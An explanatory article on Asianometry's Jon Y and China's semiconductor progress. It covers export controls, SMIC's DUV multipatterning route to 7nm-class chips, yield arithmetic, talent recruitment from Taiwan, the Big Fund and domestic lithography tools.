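# Jon Y (Asianometry) on China's semiconductor catch-up: SMIC, Huawei and domestic AI chips

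## Who Jon Y is and what he has said about Chinese chipmaking

Jon Y makes Asianometry, a YouTube channel of video essays on semiconductors, business and history. He lives in Taiwan, the home of TSMC, the world's largest foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs). He made his central claim about China in October 2024 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, where the other guest was Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. "I don't think you can stop the Chinese semiconductor industry from progressing," Jon Y said, and he called it basically impossible. He argued that Beijing now really believes in chipmaking and that other technologies grow up to fill whatever gap the export controls leave.

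By then SMIC, China's largest foundry, was already making 7nm-class processors for the electronics company Huawei, but yields were poor: many of the chips on each wafer did not work. Dwarkesh Patel asked whether those yields showed that the controls had succeeded. Jon Y disagreed: "Success means they stop. They're not stopping." By this standard, the controls would fail even if they halved the speed of China's progress or doubled its cost. He had been more careful a few minutes earlier, when he said that failure was a tough word to use without first settling what the controls were for.

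The US government stated a more modest aim. The October 2022 rules, as SemiAnalysis quoted them in September 2023, were meant "to limit the PRC's ability to obtain advanced computing chips" and its ability to develop AI further. So Jon Y can be right that China keeps progressing even if the controls achieve much of their purpose. How well they work depends largely on how fast China is moving and how far behind it remains, which his claim doesn't cover.

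### Asianometry and its material on China

In January 2025 the channel joined Stratechery Plus, technology analyst Ben Thompson's subscription bundle. According to Thompson's announcement on Stratechery, the channel had over 768,000 subscribers, 31 videos about TSMC and a 30-video course on semiconductors. The videos stayed free on YouTube, and paying subscribers got transcripts and a podcast version.

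Jon Y cares more about how factories make chips, and who pays for it, than about what AI may become. The hosts of the podcast Hear This Idea remark on this in *Jon Y (Asianometry) on Problems And Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a conversation recorded in August 2023. When they asked about artificial general intelligence (AI that could learn any intellectual task a person can do), he said he didn't spend his time on it and called it a moving goalpost. He said people at TSMC worry about getting this year's chip done. Much of the 2024 conversation is about AI, but most of its figures for Chinese wafers, AI chips and data centres came from Dylan Patel, as did the argument that China could pool its chips in one giant data centre. Jon Y was doubtful about that, because a bureaucrat put in charge of everything would be a single point of failure.

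He works mostly from published material. In ChinaTalk's *Semis 101 with Asianometry and Fabricated Knowledge*, he described starting with the history of a technology, then reading articles, scientific papers and finally textbooks. But he called mainland Chinese-language sources "pretty iffy" and found the Chinese in technical papers harder than any he had encountered before. His accounts of how the machines work are therefore better supported than anything he says about the inside of a Chinese factory.

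Jon Y's videos on China cover failures as well as successes. *Hongxin: China's Billion Dollar Semiconductor Failure*, about a foundry project that collapsed, dates from about 2020. *China's 7nm Chips: SMIC N+2* and *Can You Do 7nm Chips Without EUV?* are about two years newer, judging by the ages given on *All Things That Use Semiconductors CHIPS*, a web page that lists his videos. N+2 is SMIC's name for its 7nm-class process, and Jon Y calls it a "leap forward" in his blurb for that video. In his blurb for the other, he starts from the $150 million price of an EUV machine, the most advanced kind of chip-printing tool, and asks whether having one is really that big a deal. A companion video on the older printing technology, *Semiconductor Immersion Lithography*, comes with a plea not to discount it.

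*When TSMC Sued SMIC and Won* takes its title from a trade-secrets case. According to LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC*, TSMC sued in August 2006, accusing SMIC of "massive corporate espionage". The trial ran from September to November 2009, and the companies settled after the jury sided with TSMC.

The rest comes from four long interviews. The physicist Steve Hsu talked with him about the technology contest between the United States and China for the fourth episode of the podcast Manifold, around 2022. He spoke on Hear This Idea in August 2023 and with Dwarkesh Patel in October 2024. Thompson's interview of January 20, 2025 appears on Stratechery's *Asianometry* page.

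In that last interview he sounded less confident about China than he had three months before. He told Thompson that Chinese textbooks cover the basic ideas behind the machines well, but that turning those ideas into a profitable business is much harder because it takes large volumes of wafers and buyers willing to risk capital on untried equipment. He thought China was so far behind Japan in chemicals that he could not imagine anyone catching up. He also said that cutting Chinese factories off from the foreign engineers who know the tools would do immense damage. When Thompson asked about timing if China did get Western equipment, Jon Y said that a gap of three to five years would not surprise him and would be gone before anyone noticed.

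These are the latest dated remarks found from him on China, so they show his views only as of January 2025. They predate SMIC's trials of a Chinese-built lithography machine, which MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, dates to September 2025.

### How a factory makes a chip

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc cut from one large crystal of silicon. In the Stratechery interview Jon Y reduces the work on the wafer to a few kinds of step, which the factory repeats over and over:

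1. Deposition lays a thin film of material on the wafer. One form of it reacts the silicon with water, so that a protective layer of oxide grows on the surface.
2. The factory coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid that Japanese firms dominate.
3. Lithography shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and so transfers the pattern to the resist.
4. Etch cuts the pattern into the film, while the resist shields the parts that should stay.

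In between, the factory fires ions into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity, and lays the copper wiring that connects the transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. At the end, it tests the wafer and cuts it into individual chips, called dies.

Jon Y's figures for the number of steps vary. He told Hsu that a 3nm process has about 80 mask layers with 15 to 20 steps each, which comes to well over a thousand steps. He told Thompson that TSMC's 3nm process has 700 or 800 steps, and its successor about 20% more. Both figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because foundries don't disclose such details and people count steps differently.

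Lithography gets most of the public attention, and Jon Y thinks it gets too much. He grants that it is important, comparing it to a printing press because a single pass can print a hundred chips. On Hear This Idea, he put it at 40 to 50% of the value of a factory's equipment. (Dylan Patel gave a lower figure in 2024, 25 to 30% of the making of a chip.) But Jon Y argued that the biggest item is not necessarily the most important, because etch, deposition and the other steps have to work just as well and just as fast.

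### Nodes, DUV and EUV

A node is a generation of manufacturing process, such as 7nm, 5nm or 3nm. The number once referred to a real distance on the chip. Jon Y told the Hear This Idea hosts that this ended when the industry redesigned the transistor and, in his words, turned it on its side. After that, performance improved without a matching change in the old measurements, but foundries kept lowering the number to signal progress. He calls the number a marketing term. "7nm-class" therefore means that a chip is broadly comparable in density and performance with other firms' 7nm chips, but not necessarily that the factory makes it cheaply.

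Smaller nodes need finer patterns, and the wavelength of the light limits how fine a pattern one exposure can print. The most advanced form of deep ultraviolet lithography (DUV) uses 193nm light and is called immersion because it puts water between the lens and the wafer. Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) uses 13.5nm light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and may not ship any to China. Jon Y insists on distinguishing EUV from DUV, where ASML competes with Canon and Nikon of Japan.

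SMIC has DUV machines but no EUV. This handicap is limited because even TSMC uses EUV only for the finest layers. Jon Y told Thompson that DUV still handles about 80 or 90% of the patterning on an advanced chip. For the finest layers, a foundry without EUV has to build one pattern from several coarser ones. TechInsights' *SMIC's Next Generation Process* confirms that this method can produce 7nm features but adds a lot of complexity.

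### Yield

That complexity lowers yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work. Jon Y illustrated this to Dwarkesh Patel with a quick calculation in which a thousand steps, each done 98 or 99% right, result in a yield of 40%.

The principle is sound, but his arithmetic is far off. If a die has the same chance *p* of surviving each step, and the steps fail independently, the yield after *n* steps is *pⁿ*. At 99% a step, a thousand steps leave about four good dies in 100,000. A 40% yield over the same thousand steps requires a survival rate of just over 99.9% at each one. His error understates his point, since even a mediocre yield requires near-perfect work at every step.

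The formula simplifies what happens in real factories. In the Stratechery interview, Jon Y said that, as far as he understood it, yield problems mostly come from newly added steps and from the way steps affect one another. A foundry can find and fix such faults, so a poor yield on a new process may improve with practice. This is one reason a low early yield figure for SMIC is less conclusive than it seems.

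### Logic and memory

The chips discussed so far are logic chips, the processors that calculate. Computers also need memory chips, and the most common kind, DRAM, stores each bit as a small electric charge. Factories make both with much the same equipment, but memory is more repetitive, and Jon Y told Thompson that it depends more on materials and scale. Taiwan has succeeded in logic, but it tried and failed to build a DRAM industry to challenge Samsung.

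For AI, he ranks memory as perhaps more important than logic. He said on Hear This Idea that the arithmetic inside an AI chip is simple, mostly multiplying and adding. The hard part is fetching the model's stored numbers quickly enough, because the memory sits outside the processor and each fetch takes time and power. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) eases this problem by stacking memory dies and placing the stack beside the processor. A country that wants its own AI chips therefore has to learn to make HBM as well as logic, or find a supplier willing to sell it HBM.

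### Export controls from 2019 to 2025

Washington and its allies have tightened the rules a piece at a time.

- **2019:** The US Commerce Department puts Huawei on its Entity List, whose members American firms may supply only under licence. The Dutch government lets ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China lapse.
- **2020:** New US rules stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. In December SMIC joins the Entity List.
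- **October 2022:** The US restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the tools for making advanced chips.
- **2023:** Japan and the Netherlands join in with limits on their own chipmaking tools, the subject of a May interview that Thompson, in *ASML*, lists. In October the US tightens its limits on AI chips, which catches the A800 and H800 that Nvidia had designed for China.
- **December 2024:** The US restricts HBM and further tools.
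- **2025:** In April the US restricts the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made to fit the earlier rules. Stratechery took this to mean that Nvidia would probably never sell AI accelerators in China again. The government relented in July, and in December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers.

In ChinaTalk's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*, the host, Jordan Schneider, pointed out that Huawei and SMIC needed licences for practically any dealing with an American company. Dylan Patel answered that the licences hardly mattered, because a Chinese buyer could set up any number of shell companies. His firm, SemiAnalysis, also complained in September 2023 that the Commerce Department had set its export-control thresholds too loosely to hold China back.

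Jon Y doubts that any set of controls could stop China. That goes further than blaming loose thresholds and shell companies, which tighter rules and better enforcement could still address. But he said this two months before Washington restricted HBM, when the controls fell mainly on logic chips and the tools for making them.

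## How SMIC made 7nm-class chips without EUV

TSMC and Intel had both already made 7nm-class chips with DUV machines when Jon Y asked *Can You Do 7nm Chips Without EUV?* Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) report in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that TSMC used ASML's 1980i, an immersion DUV machine, to bring its first 7nm process up to more than 100,000 wafers a month. Chinese factories could still import that model in September 2023.

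The route was known but difficult, and Intel got stuck on it for years with the process it first called 10nm and later renamed Intel 7. In the Stratechery interview, Jon Y said nobody outside Intel really knows what went wrong, but the plan was too ambitious. Intel wanted to double the density of its 14nm process in one step, while TSMC moved in smaller steps. Intel's designers had also designed products for a process the factory couldn't deliver, and redoing them took two years.

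### Why one exposure cannot print the finest lines

Light spreads out as it passes through the openings in a mask, so lines that sit too close together blur into one. Engineers describe spacing by pitch, the distance from one line to the same point on the next. The smallest pitch that a single exposure can print is:

pitch = 2 × k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. The factor k₁ covers everything else about the process and has a physical minimum of 0.25. The best immersion DUV machines use 193nm light and have an NA of 1.35, which gives a limit of about 71.5nm. A standard EUV machine, with 13.5nm light and an NA of 0.33, has a limit of about 20nm. Neither quite reaches its limit in production.

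Ahmad and Wagner's SemiAnalysis teardown, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (2026), found a pitch of 80 to 82nm on the middle wiring layers of SMIC's newest phone chip, which a single DUV exposure can print. The pitch on the lowest layer is 32.5nm, which is too fine for one exposure.

### Getting fine lines from coarse ones

The most direct way round the limit is litho-etch-litho-etch. The factory prints every second line at an 80nm pitch and etches those lines into a hard layer that preserves them. It then coats the wafer with fresh resist, shifts to a second mask, prints the missing lines in between and etches again. The finished pattern has a pitch of 40nm. (Jon Y used the phrase more loosely with Thompson, for the way printing and etching alternate throughout a chip.)

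This method's weakness is alignment, which engineers call overlay. Suppose the lines and gaps should all be 20nm wide. If the second exposure lands 3nm to one side, one gap shrinks to 17nm and the next grows to 23nm. Neighbouring wires may then touch, or a connection from the layer above may miss its target.

Self-aligned double patterning avoids the second exposure for the lines themselves:

1. The factory prints sacrificial lines, called mandrels, at a pitch of 80nm.
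2. It deposits a thin, even film over their tops and sides.
3. It etches straight down until the film survives only on the side walls.
4. It removes the mandrels. Each one leaves two thin walls behind, so the walls have a pitch of 40nm.
5. It etches the layer underneath, with the walls as the mask.

The thickness of the film now sets the width of each line. The factory doesn't have to align anything with an earlier exposure until it trims the pattern. It always has to trim, because the film forms a closed loop around each mandrel. The method also works best for straight parallel lines, which leaves chip designers less freedom.

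Self-aligned quadruple patterning repeats the process, using the first set of walls as mandrels for a second set, so each printed line becomes four. Ahmad and Wagner concluded that SMIC makes the fins of its newest transistors this way, starting from a printed pitch of 128nm and ending at 32nm. The lowest wiring layer, with a pitch of 32.5nm, needs it too. Doubling would require a printed pitch of 65nm, which is below the DUV limit. Quadrupling starts from 130nm, which DUV can print easily. But any unevenness in the first film carries through to the second, so evenly spaced final lines require two rounds of near-perfect deposition and etching.

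All this supports Jon Y's complaint that lithography gets too much attention. He told Thompson that etch is "very underrated". In quadruple patterning, the lithography machine draws only the coarse guide lines, and etch and deposition produce the fine ones. He went further with Dwarkesh Patel, saying it is "not exactly true" that lithography is the linchpin of the system.

Doug O'Laughlin, who writes the newsletter Fabricated Knowledge, gave lithography more weight on ChinaTalk. He said that it defines the pitches and that the other tools can probably work at whatever precision it sets. He has a point, since etch and deposition can only divide a pitch that a scanner has already printed, and every division lengthens the process. SMIC also still depends on foreign suppliers for etch and deposition tools. Jon Y named Lam Research and Applied Materials of the United States and Tokyo Electron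 of Japan as the big suppliers.

### What the extra steps cost

The first drawback of working without EUV is slower production. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC's 7nm process has more than 60 printed layers, about 40 of them critical, and assumed that one machine could print 165 layers an hour. At that rate, each wafer needs about 22 minutes of scanner time. Splitting a layer into two exposures adds another pass through the scanner, plus more coating, etching, cleaning and measuring.

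They also estimated the cost of moving to 5nm without EUV. Lithography would cost 55 to 60% more, but it makes up only about 30% of the cost of processing a 5nm wafer, so they put the total increase at about 20%, though their own inputs give 17 or 18%. The estimate leaves out yield, which they expected to be lower.

In the corrected version of Jon Y's thousand-step calculation, his 40% yield requires about 99.91% success at each step. Adding 200 steps of the same quality lowers the yield to about 34%. To get back to 40%, the factory would have to raise the success rate of all 1,200 steps to about 99.92%, which means eliminating roughly one failure in six across the whole line.

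### From a bitcoin miner to a phone

Outsiders learned of SMIC's unannounced 7nm process when TechInsights bought a chip on the open market and took it apart. It was a bitcoin-mining chip from MinerVa, which gave July 2021 as the start of production. SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* reported the find in July 2022 and gave the die's size as 19.3 mm². Each mining machine held 360 of the chips.

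A mining chip is an easy first product because it is small and does one repetitive job. TechInsights thought at the time that SMIC could make very few such chips. But TechInsights measured 7nm features on the chip, and its further study, *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, found many similarities with TSMC's 7nm process.

That title claims too much. TechInsights itself had explained that a teardown reveals structures, materials and dimensions, but not the machines that produced them. The case that SMIC used DUV rests on which machines it could buy. Its best DUV machines came from ASML, so SMIC did have Western equipment, though not the newest.

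The naming was also inconsistent. SemiAnalysis first called the miner's process N+2 but later called it N+1, as TechInsights did. Dylan Patel described N+1 on ChinaTalk as roughly a 10nm process.

The second find, much harder to dismiss, came in 2023, when TechInsights opened Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone and found the Kirin 9000S, a 107 mm² processor made on SMIC's N+2. Its features were clearly finer than a 14nm chip's and coarser than a 5nm chip's. TSMC had made Huawei's previous flagship chip, the 105 mm² Kirin 9000, on its 5nm process, so Huawei had gone back a generation to return to the market.

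A phone processor combines many kinds of circuit on one die, including SRAM, a fast on-chip memory. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* describes N+2 as the first non-EUV, 7nm-class process the firm had seen from a Chinese foundry that could support all of these circuits.

Patel and colleagues dismissed some commentators' guess that only 10% of these chips worked, though they admitted that their evidence was soft. Their sources in China put the defect rate at about 0.14 per square centimetre, roughly twice TSMC's. The wires and transistors in TechInsights' images looked clean and straight. Performance also varied little from phone to phone, whereas a maker struggling with a bad process often has to accept slower chips along with the good ones.

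SMIC was still on N+2 almost two years after the Mate 60 Pro. TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) reported that the processor in the laptop Huawei launched in May 2025, which was rumoured to be a 5nm chip, was made on N+2.

### N+3 and the argument over its name

The next process appeared at the end of 2025 in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process as N+3. Ahmad and Wagner published detailed measurements in June 2026, with a cheap phone chip made on TSMC's N6 for comparison. N6 is a refined version of TSMC's 7nm process, and it uses EUV.

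| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63nm | 57nm | 57nm |
| Height of a standard logic cell | 252nm | 228nm | 240nm |
| Pitch of the lowest wiring layer | 40nm | 32.5nm | 40nm |

N+3 packs 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, against 107.7 million for N6. Fine lines account for only part of this density. SMIC also makes the cells shorter by placing the electrical contact directly on top of the working part of each transistor's gate, whereas N6 puts it off to the side.

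One visible drawback of SMIC's method is that the trenches for the chip's finest wires narrow towards the bottom, more so than on the layers above. Ahmad and Wagner judged N+3 to be behind N6 in maturity and cost, despite its density. The finished processor is also far behind the leading chips. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. Huawei's core design accounts for part of that gap, so the gap doesn't measure SMIC's process alone.

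Even TechInsights has been inconsistent about whether N+3 counts as 5nm. In June 2025, before it had seen an N+3 chip, it called N+3 a 5nm process. On December 11 it described N+3 as a scaled version of 7nm, "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, in *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro on SMIC* (2025), it described N+3's performance as approaching 5nm class. Wccftech placed the process between 7nm and 5nm in *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*, while heise online considered it closest to an improved 7nm in *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. Ahmad and Wagner call it SMIC's third-generation 7nm process.

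The density figures support classing N+3 as a 7nm process. Ahmad and Wagner treat about 138 million transistors per square millimetre as equal to TSMC's 5nm. By that measure, N+3's density is only about a fifth of the way from N6's to 5nm's. It is also lower than SemiAnalysis expected in 2023, when Patel and colleagues forecast a true 5nm chip from SMIC in 2025 or 2026 and thought a density above 130 million was possible.

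The 32.5nm wiring pitch made headlines because it is tighter than the 36nm pitch in Intel's newest processors, which are made on its 18A process. Tom's Hardware reported this as a significant advance for China, but added that N+3 is not really competitive with 18A. Intel had less need to squeeze these wires because it moved the power supply to the back of the wafer, which left more room at the front.

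TechInsights' newsletter, *The Chip Insider®*, dismissed talk of an advance. It put SMIC six years behind the leaders, up from four in 2023. If both figures are right, SMIC made about one year's worth of progress in three years. Jon Y's remark that the Chinese are "not stopping" would still be true, but they would also be falling further behind.

Ahmad and Wagner sketch a possible N+4 process, still using DUV, that would match TSMC's 5nm in density. It would need a pitch of about 35nm on another wiring layer, which is too fine for double patterning and would require more quadruple patterning. They consider each change plausible on its own, but expect the move to N+4 to take longer and cost more than the step from N+2 to N+3, with less margin for error.

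### Why a working phone chip does not settle the matter for AI

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) concluded that N+3 is good enough for phones but not viable for data-centre AI chips. It said the limits of DUV and the newness of the process would lead to low yields on the much larger dies of AI chips. The firm's analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy, quoted by 3DTested, also expected "significant yield challenges" on N+3, mainly because of its tightly packed wiring.

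The published summary gives no yield figures, but the reasoning is easy to check. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies that escape them all is:

Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. SMIC doesn't publish D. The middle column below uses an illustrative 0.2, and the others show a much cleaner process and a much dirtier one. The 0.07 is about what Patel and colleagues' hearsay implies for TSMC.

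| Die | D = 0.07 | D = 0.2 | D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinerVa miner, 19.3 mm² | 99% | 96% | 91% |
| Kirin 9000S, 107 mm² | 93% | 81% | 59% |
| Kirin 9030, about 140 mm² | 91% | 76% | 50% |
| Larger die, 400 mm² | 76% | 45% | 14% |
| Very large die, 665 mm² | 63% | 26% | 4% |

At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, each working 665 mm² die uses about 19 times as much wafer as a working Kirin 9000S, though its area is only about six times as large. At the highest defect density, a phone maker could still accept the yield, but the maker of the largest chip would have to discard 24 out of 25 dies. The mining chip would have yielded well on almost any process, so its success in 2021 was very little evidence about yield. The 10% yield that sceptics suggested for the Kirin 9000S would imply more than two defects per square centimetre, about 15 times the figure SemiAnalysis had heard.

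Real yields can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. They can be higher because defects tend to cluster, which spares more large dies than random scatter would. Designers can also include spare cores and switch off faulty ones, or join two smaller dies in one package. Yields can be lower because the formula counts only dies with fatal defects as losses, not those that work but run too slowly or draw too much power. Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk that these slow or inefficient dies account for most of the industry's yield loss.

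Foundries usually start a new process on small chips and move to large ones as defects decrease, so the March 2026 judgment may not hold permanently. It also applies only to N+3, and SMIC by then had more than two years of experience with N+2.

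## People, state money and home-made tools: why Jon Y thinks controls cannot stop China

Jon Y credits SMIC's progress more to its engineers than to its machines. He ends his video about one of those engineers, Liang Mong Song, by saying that the important thing in chipmaking is "the people", not EUV machines. The Taiwanese publisher Business Next printed the video's script.

### Recruits from Taiwan

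Jon Y thinks many of the spurts in China's chip industry began with talent from Taiwan. Richard Chang ran a Taiwanese foundry called Worldwide Semiconductor until TSMC bought it. He stayed at TSMC for eight or nine months, then left for Shanghai and founded SMIC in April 2000. Jon Y told Dwarkesh Patel that Chang was a fervently religious man who wanted to bring his faith to China, and that a "conga line" of Taiwanese engineers flew over to join him.

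SMIC began volume production suspiciously quickly. According to TwinMind's *When TSMC Sued SMIC and Won*, a machine-written summary of Jon Y's video, SMIC got there six months after installing its equipment, when a foundry in China typically needed 21 to 30 months for a new process. TSMC first sued SMIC in the United States in December 2003. InternetNews' *TSMC Accuses Chinese Rival of Pirating* reported TSMC's allegation that SMIC had hired more than 100 TSMC employees and asked some of them for trade secrets.

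SMIC settled in 2005 for $175 million, more than its whole profit for 2004, and agreed to return the stolen documents, about 500,000 pages in all. TSMC filed the better-known suit in August 2006, saying SMIC had kept the documents and continued copying. After the jury's verdict in 2009, SMIC paid another $200 million and gave TSMC a 10% stake, and Chang resigned.

According to TwinMind's account of the video, the litigation held SMIC back for a decade. Customers distrusted the company, and its engineers could not improve a process they had copied but did not understand. The script about Liang more bluntly describes TSMC as "cutting the legs off a dangerous challenger".

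### Liang Mong Song

Liang earned a doctorate at Berkeley, worked at the American chip company AMD, and joined TSMC's research department in 1992. He helped develop TSMC's first process with copper wiring, which began shipping in 2003. A few years later, TSMC gave a top research post to a rival and moved Liang to a small unit working on older technology. He resigned in February 2009.

Liang next joined Samsung, officially in July 2011, with 10 to 20 TSMC engineers. Samsung was working towards a 20nm process, but Liang had it go straight from 28nm to 14nm and adopt a new transistor shape. Samsung beat TSMC to that generation in 2015. TSMC had meanwhile sued Liang for breaking his non-compete agreement. It lost the first trial but won the second, and the court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015.

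SMIC hired him in 2017. He insisted on picking 200 engineers from Taiwan and South Korea himself, and SMIC's recruiters spent more than a year in a hotel in Hsinchu, TSMC's home city, signing them up. He became co-chief executive in charge of advanced processes. The yield of SMIC's 28nm process rose from 60% to more than 80%, but a Taiwanese competitor was already at 98%, so he pushed the company on to 14nm and then 7nm. MinerVa's mining chip went into production about four years after he arrived.

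In 2024 Jon Y told Dwarkesh Patel that Liang was "like 78". But in his own script Liang is 40 in 1992, which would make him about 72 at the time of the interview. Jon Y may have been thinking of Chiang Shang-yi, Liang's former boss at TSMC, who also went to SMIC and was 76 in late 2021, according to the script.

The dates don't show how much of the progress was Liang's, though they fit the story of a brilliant defector. Jon Y credits him with lifting Samsung past TSMC "near single-handedly", but says later in the same script that teams, not individuals, ship chips. Liang arrived at SMIC with 200 other engineers, and his state-backed employer was willing to pay for them.

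A 2021 survey by CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, better supports the general point. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, seven industry experts named skilled people as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment. They rated talent about as important as investment, blueprints and machines to inspect combined.

### Masters, apprentices and spies

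Jon Y puts people first because so much of the knowledge is unwritten. An industry contact told him that etch skills pass from master to apprentice, and that America lost them when the new apprentices were in Taiwan instead. He sees the same thing in Japanese photoresist. In the Stratechery interview, he guessed that five or ten people in America might know a given type of resist, whereas a Japanese company can have a roomful of PhDs study it for 30 years.

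When Dwarkesh Patel asked Jon Y what he would do in Xi Jinping's place to catch up in AI, he said he would contact every Chinese national with family back home and ask for recipes and suppliers. But he doubts that stolen secrets explain much by themselves. East Germany and the Soviet Union ran their chip industries on a "conveyor belt of secrets", he said, and "could never mass produce it". He thinks something else must account for Huawei's success, and pointed to its punishing hours and culture of "struggle". Dylan Patel thought Huawei had certainly stolen secrets and was also very good at engineering.

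SMIC's history fits this view, since copying gave it a fast start and then left it stuck. But the importance of unwritten knowledge both supports and weakens the case that controls can't work. It helps China that export rules on machines don't stop engineers from changing employers. But these skills take decades to pass on, and some of the experts work for foreign toolmakers. Jon Y told Thompson that even a manager in TSMC's lithography bay has no idea how the machine works and relies on others, such as the manufacturer, to explain how to use it.

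### What the Big Fund bought

State money is the second part of the explanation. China set up its national semiconductor investment fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014 and has raised money for it three times. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* gives the amounts.

| Phase | Size | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan ($21.8 billion) | SMIC, the memory maker YMTC, toolmakers such as NAURA and Piotech |
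| 2019 | 204 billion yuan ($29 billion) | More specialised suppliers, including makers of etching and testing equipment |
| 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | AI chips and chipmaking equipment, lithography included |

Asia Society's *China's Big Fund 3.0* describes how the fund's second phase shifted towards equipment, and AI Futures Project lists lithography as a target of the third phase.

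The Big Fund's three phases total about $98 billion. In Asian Century Stocks' *10 Questions with Jon Y at Asianometry*, an interview from around the launch of the third phase, Jon Y put TSMC's capital spending for that year at $30 billion. At that rate, the money the fund has raised for China's whole chip industry over more than a decade would cover a little over three years of TSMC's capital spending. The fund is only part of what the Chinese state spends on chips, though.

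Asked whether the new fund would help SMIC and YMTC catch up, Jon Y said he expected Chinese firms to dominate memory, but he thought SMIC would struggle to run its processes economically against TSMC because "volume in semiconductors is everything". He would bet on SMIC against virtually everyone else, "if allowed to".

When the same interviewer asked about the conglomerates of Japan and South Korea, he said that governments there had given entrepreneurs public assets and cheap loans. Some built big companies and others failed, and the best got more cheap money. He also said that Taiwan had spent decades on industrial policy for health and medicine and it hadn't worked. In his view, then, state money helps when it goes to capable people and governments keep backing the ones who deliver.

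IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, similarly credits China's competitive, decentralised policy as well as its subsidies. Huawei's rise may be weakening that competition. According to the policy journal American Affairs, other Chinese chip firms are wary of Huawei's growing dominance, and SMIC is under pressure to push its foreign machines to their limits to make Huawei's designs. Jon Y had asked Dylan Patel in 2024 whether Huawei was bad for the rest of Chinese technology. Patel replied that it was hard to say because Huawei was so capable.

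### Hongxin and the arrests

The usual example of wasted Chinese chip money is Hongxin, also known as HSMC, a foundry project in Wuhan that Jon Y calls a "dumpster fire". Caixin's *Four Things to Know About China's $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ* (2021) reported that Hongxin was dismissing its staff after struggling to survive for more than a year. The $18.5 billion in the title is the size of the project, not the amount lost. According to ChinaTalk's *Billion Dollar Heist*, its promoters were scammers with high-school educations who persuaded a district government to invest billions of yuan.

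Hongxin's failure is weak evidence about the Big Fund, however. Ding (2020), in *How China's would-be silicon savior became a debt-ridden disappointment*, cites a local government report that the company had failed to get money from the national chip programmes. The failure is harder to reconcile with Jon Y's emphasis on people, because Chiang Shang-yi, who had run research at TSMC, left SMIC to join Hongxin and could not save it.

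The Big Fund had its own scandal in 2022, when investigators detained at least three of its senior executives and the minister in charge of industrial policy. Taipei Times (2022) found the timing intriguing because the fund's first phase had backed 23 companies and produced several national champions. Fortune (2024) called the record of the first two phases mixed. Beijing responded by raising a third phase larger than either of them.

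Poor yields and high costs would force a private foundry to give up advanced chips, but SMIC can keep making them as long as the government thinks they are worth the losses. This is the strongest reason to believe Jon Y's claim that controls won't make China stop.

### Closing the loop

His third argument is that China will replace whatever the controls withhold. He told Dwarkesh Patel that lithography is not a linchpin because, when someone keeps putting pressure on one area, "other things will start developing to close that loop".

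He described how this can work when he explained TSMC's purchasing to Thompson. TSMC dislikes depending on a single supplier, so it gives a second toolmaker a specification and a price and promises to buy the tool if it passes. Export controls give Chinese toolmakers similar customers, because a factory that can't count on American tools has good reason to help a local firm improve. CSET expects the Chinese toolmakers to spend some of the extra revenue on research into more advanced tools.

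Chinese toolmakers have made the most progress outside lithography. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported that they now outsell the American company KLA in etch and deposition. KLA mainly sells inspection equipment, so outselling it in those areas is a modest achievement, but Chinese factories have been buying more domestic etching, deposition and cleaning tools.

Chip design can also make up for some of the shortfall. In October 2026 Huawei's Richard Yu acknowledged that China still relied on DUV and that EUV remained essential for advanced chips. According to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware* (2026), Huawei's answer is "LogicFolding", a layout that spreads circuits over more than one layer to shorten the wires between them. Signals travel a shorter distance, so the chip runs faster without smaller transistors.

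Lithography is much harder to replace. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, has begun making immersion DUV machines with teams from two older Chinese lithography firms, SMEE and Yuliangsheng. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) puts planned output at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC among the expected customers. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported in July that the company had delivered the first five for testing.

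ASML shipped 131 immersion DUV machines in 2025, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*. Five machines is under 4% of that, and 20 is about 15%. China imported roughly 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024, so at 20 a year Aishengna would need nine years to build as many. Its machines are also worse than ASML's and rely on critical parts from abroad, mostly from Japan. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase pointed out that investors can't learn anything from a handful of machines about reliability over thousands of wafers.

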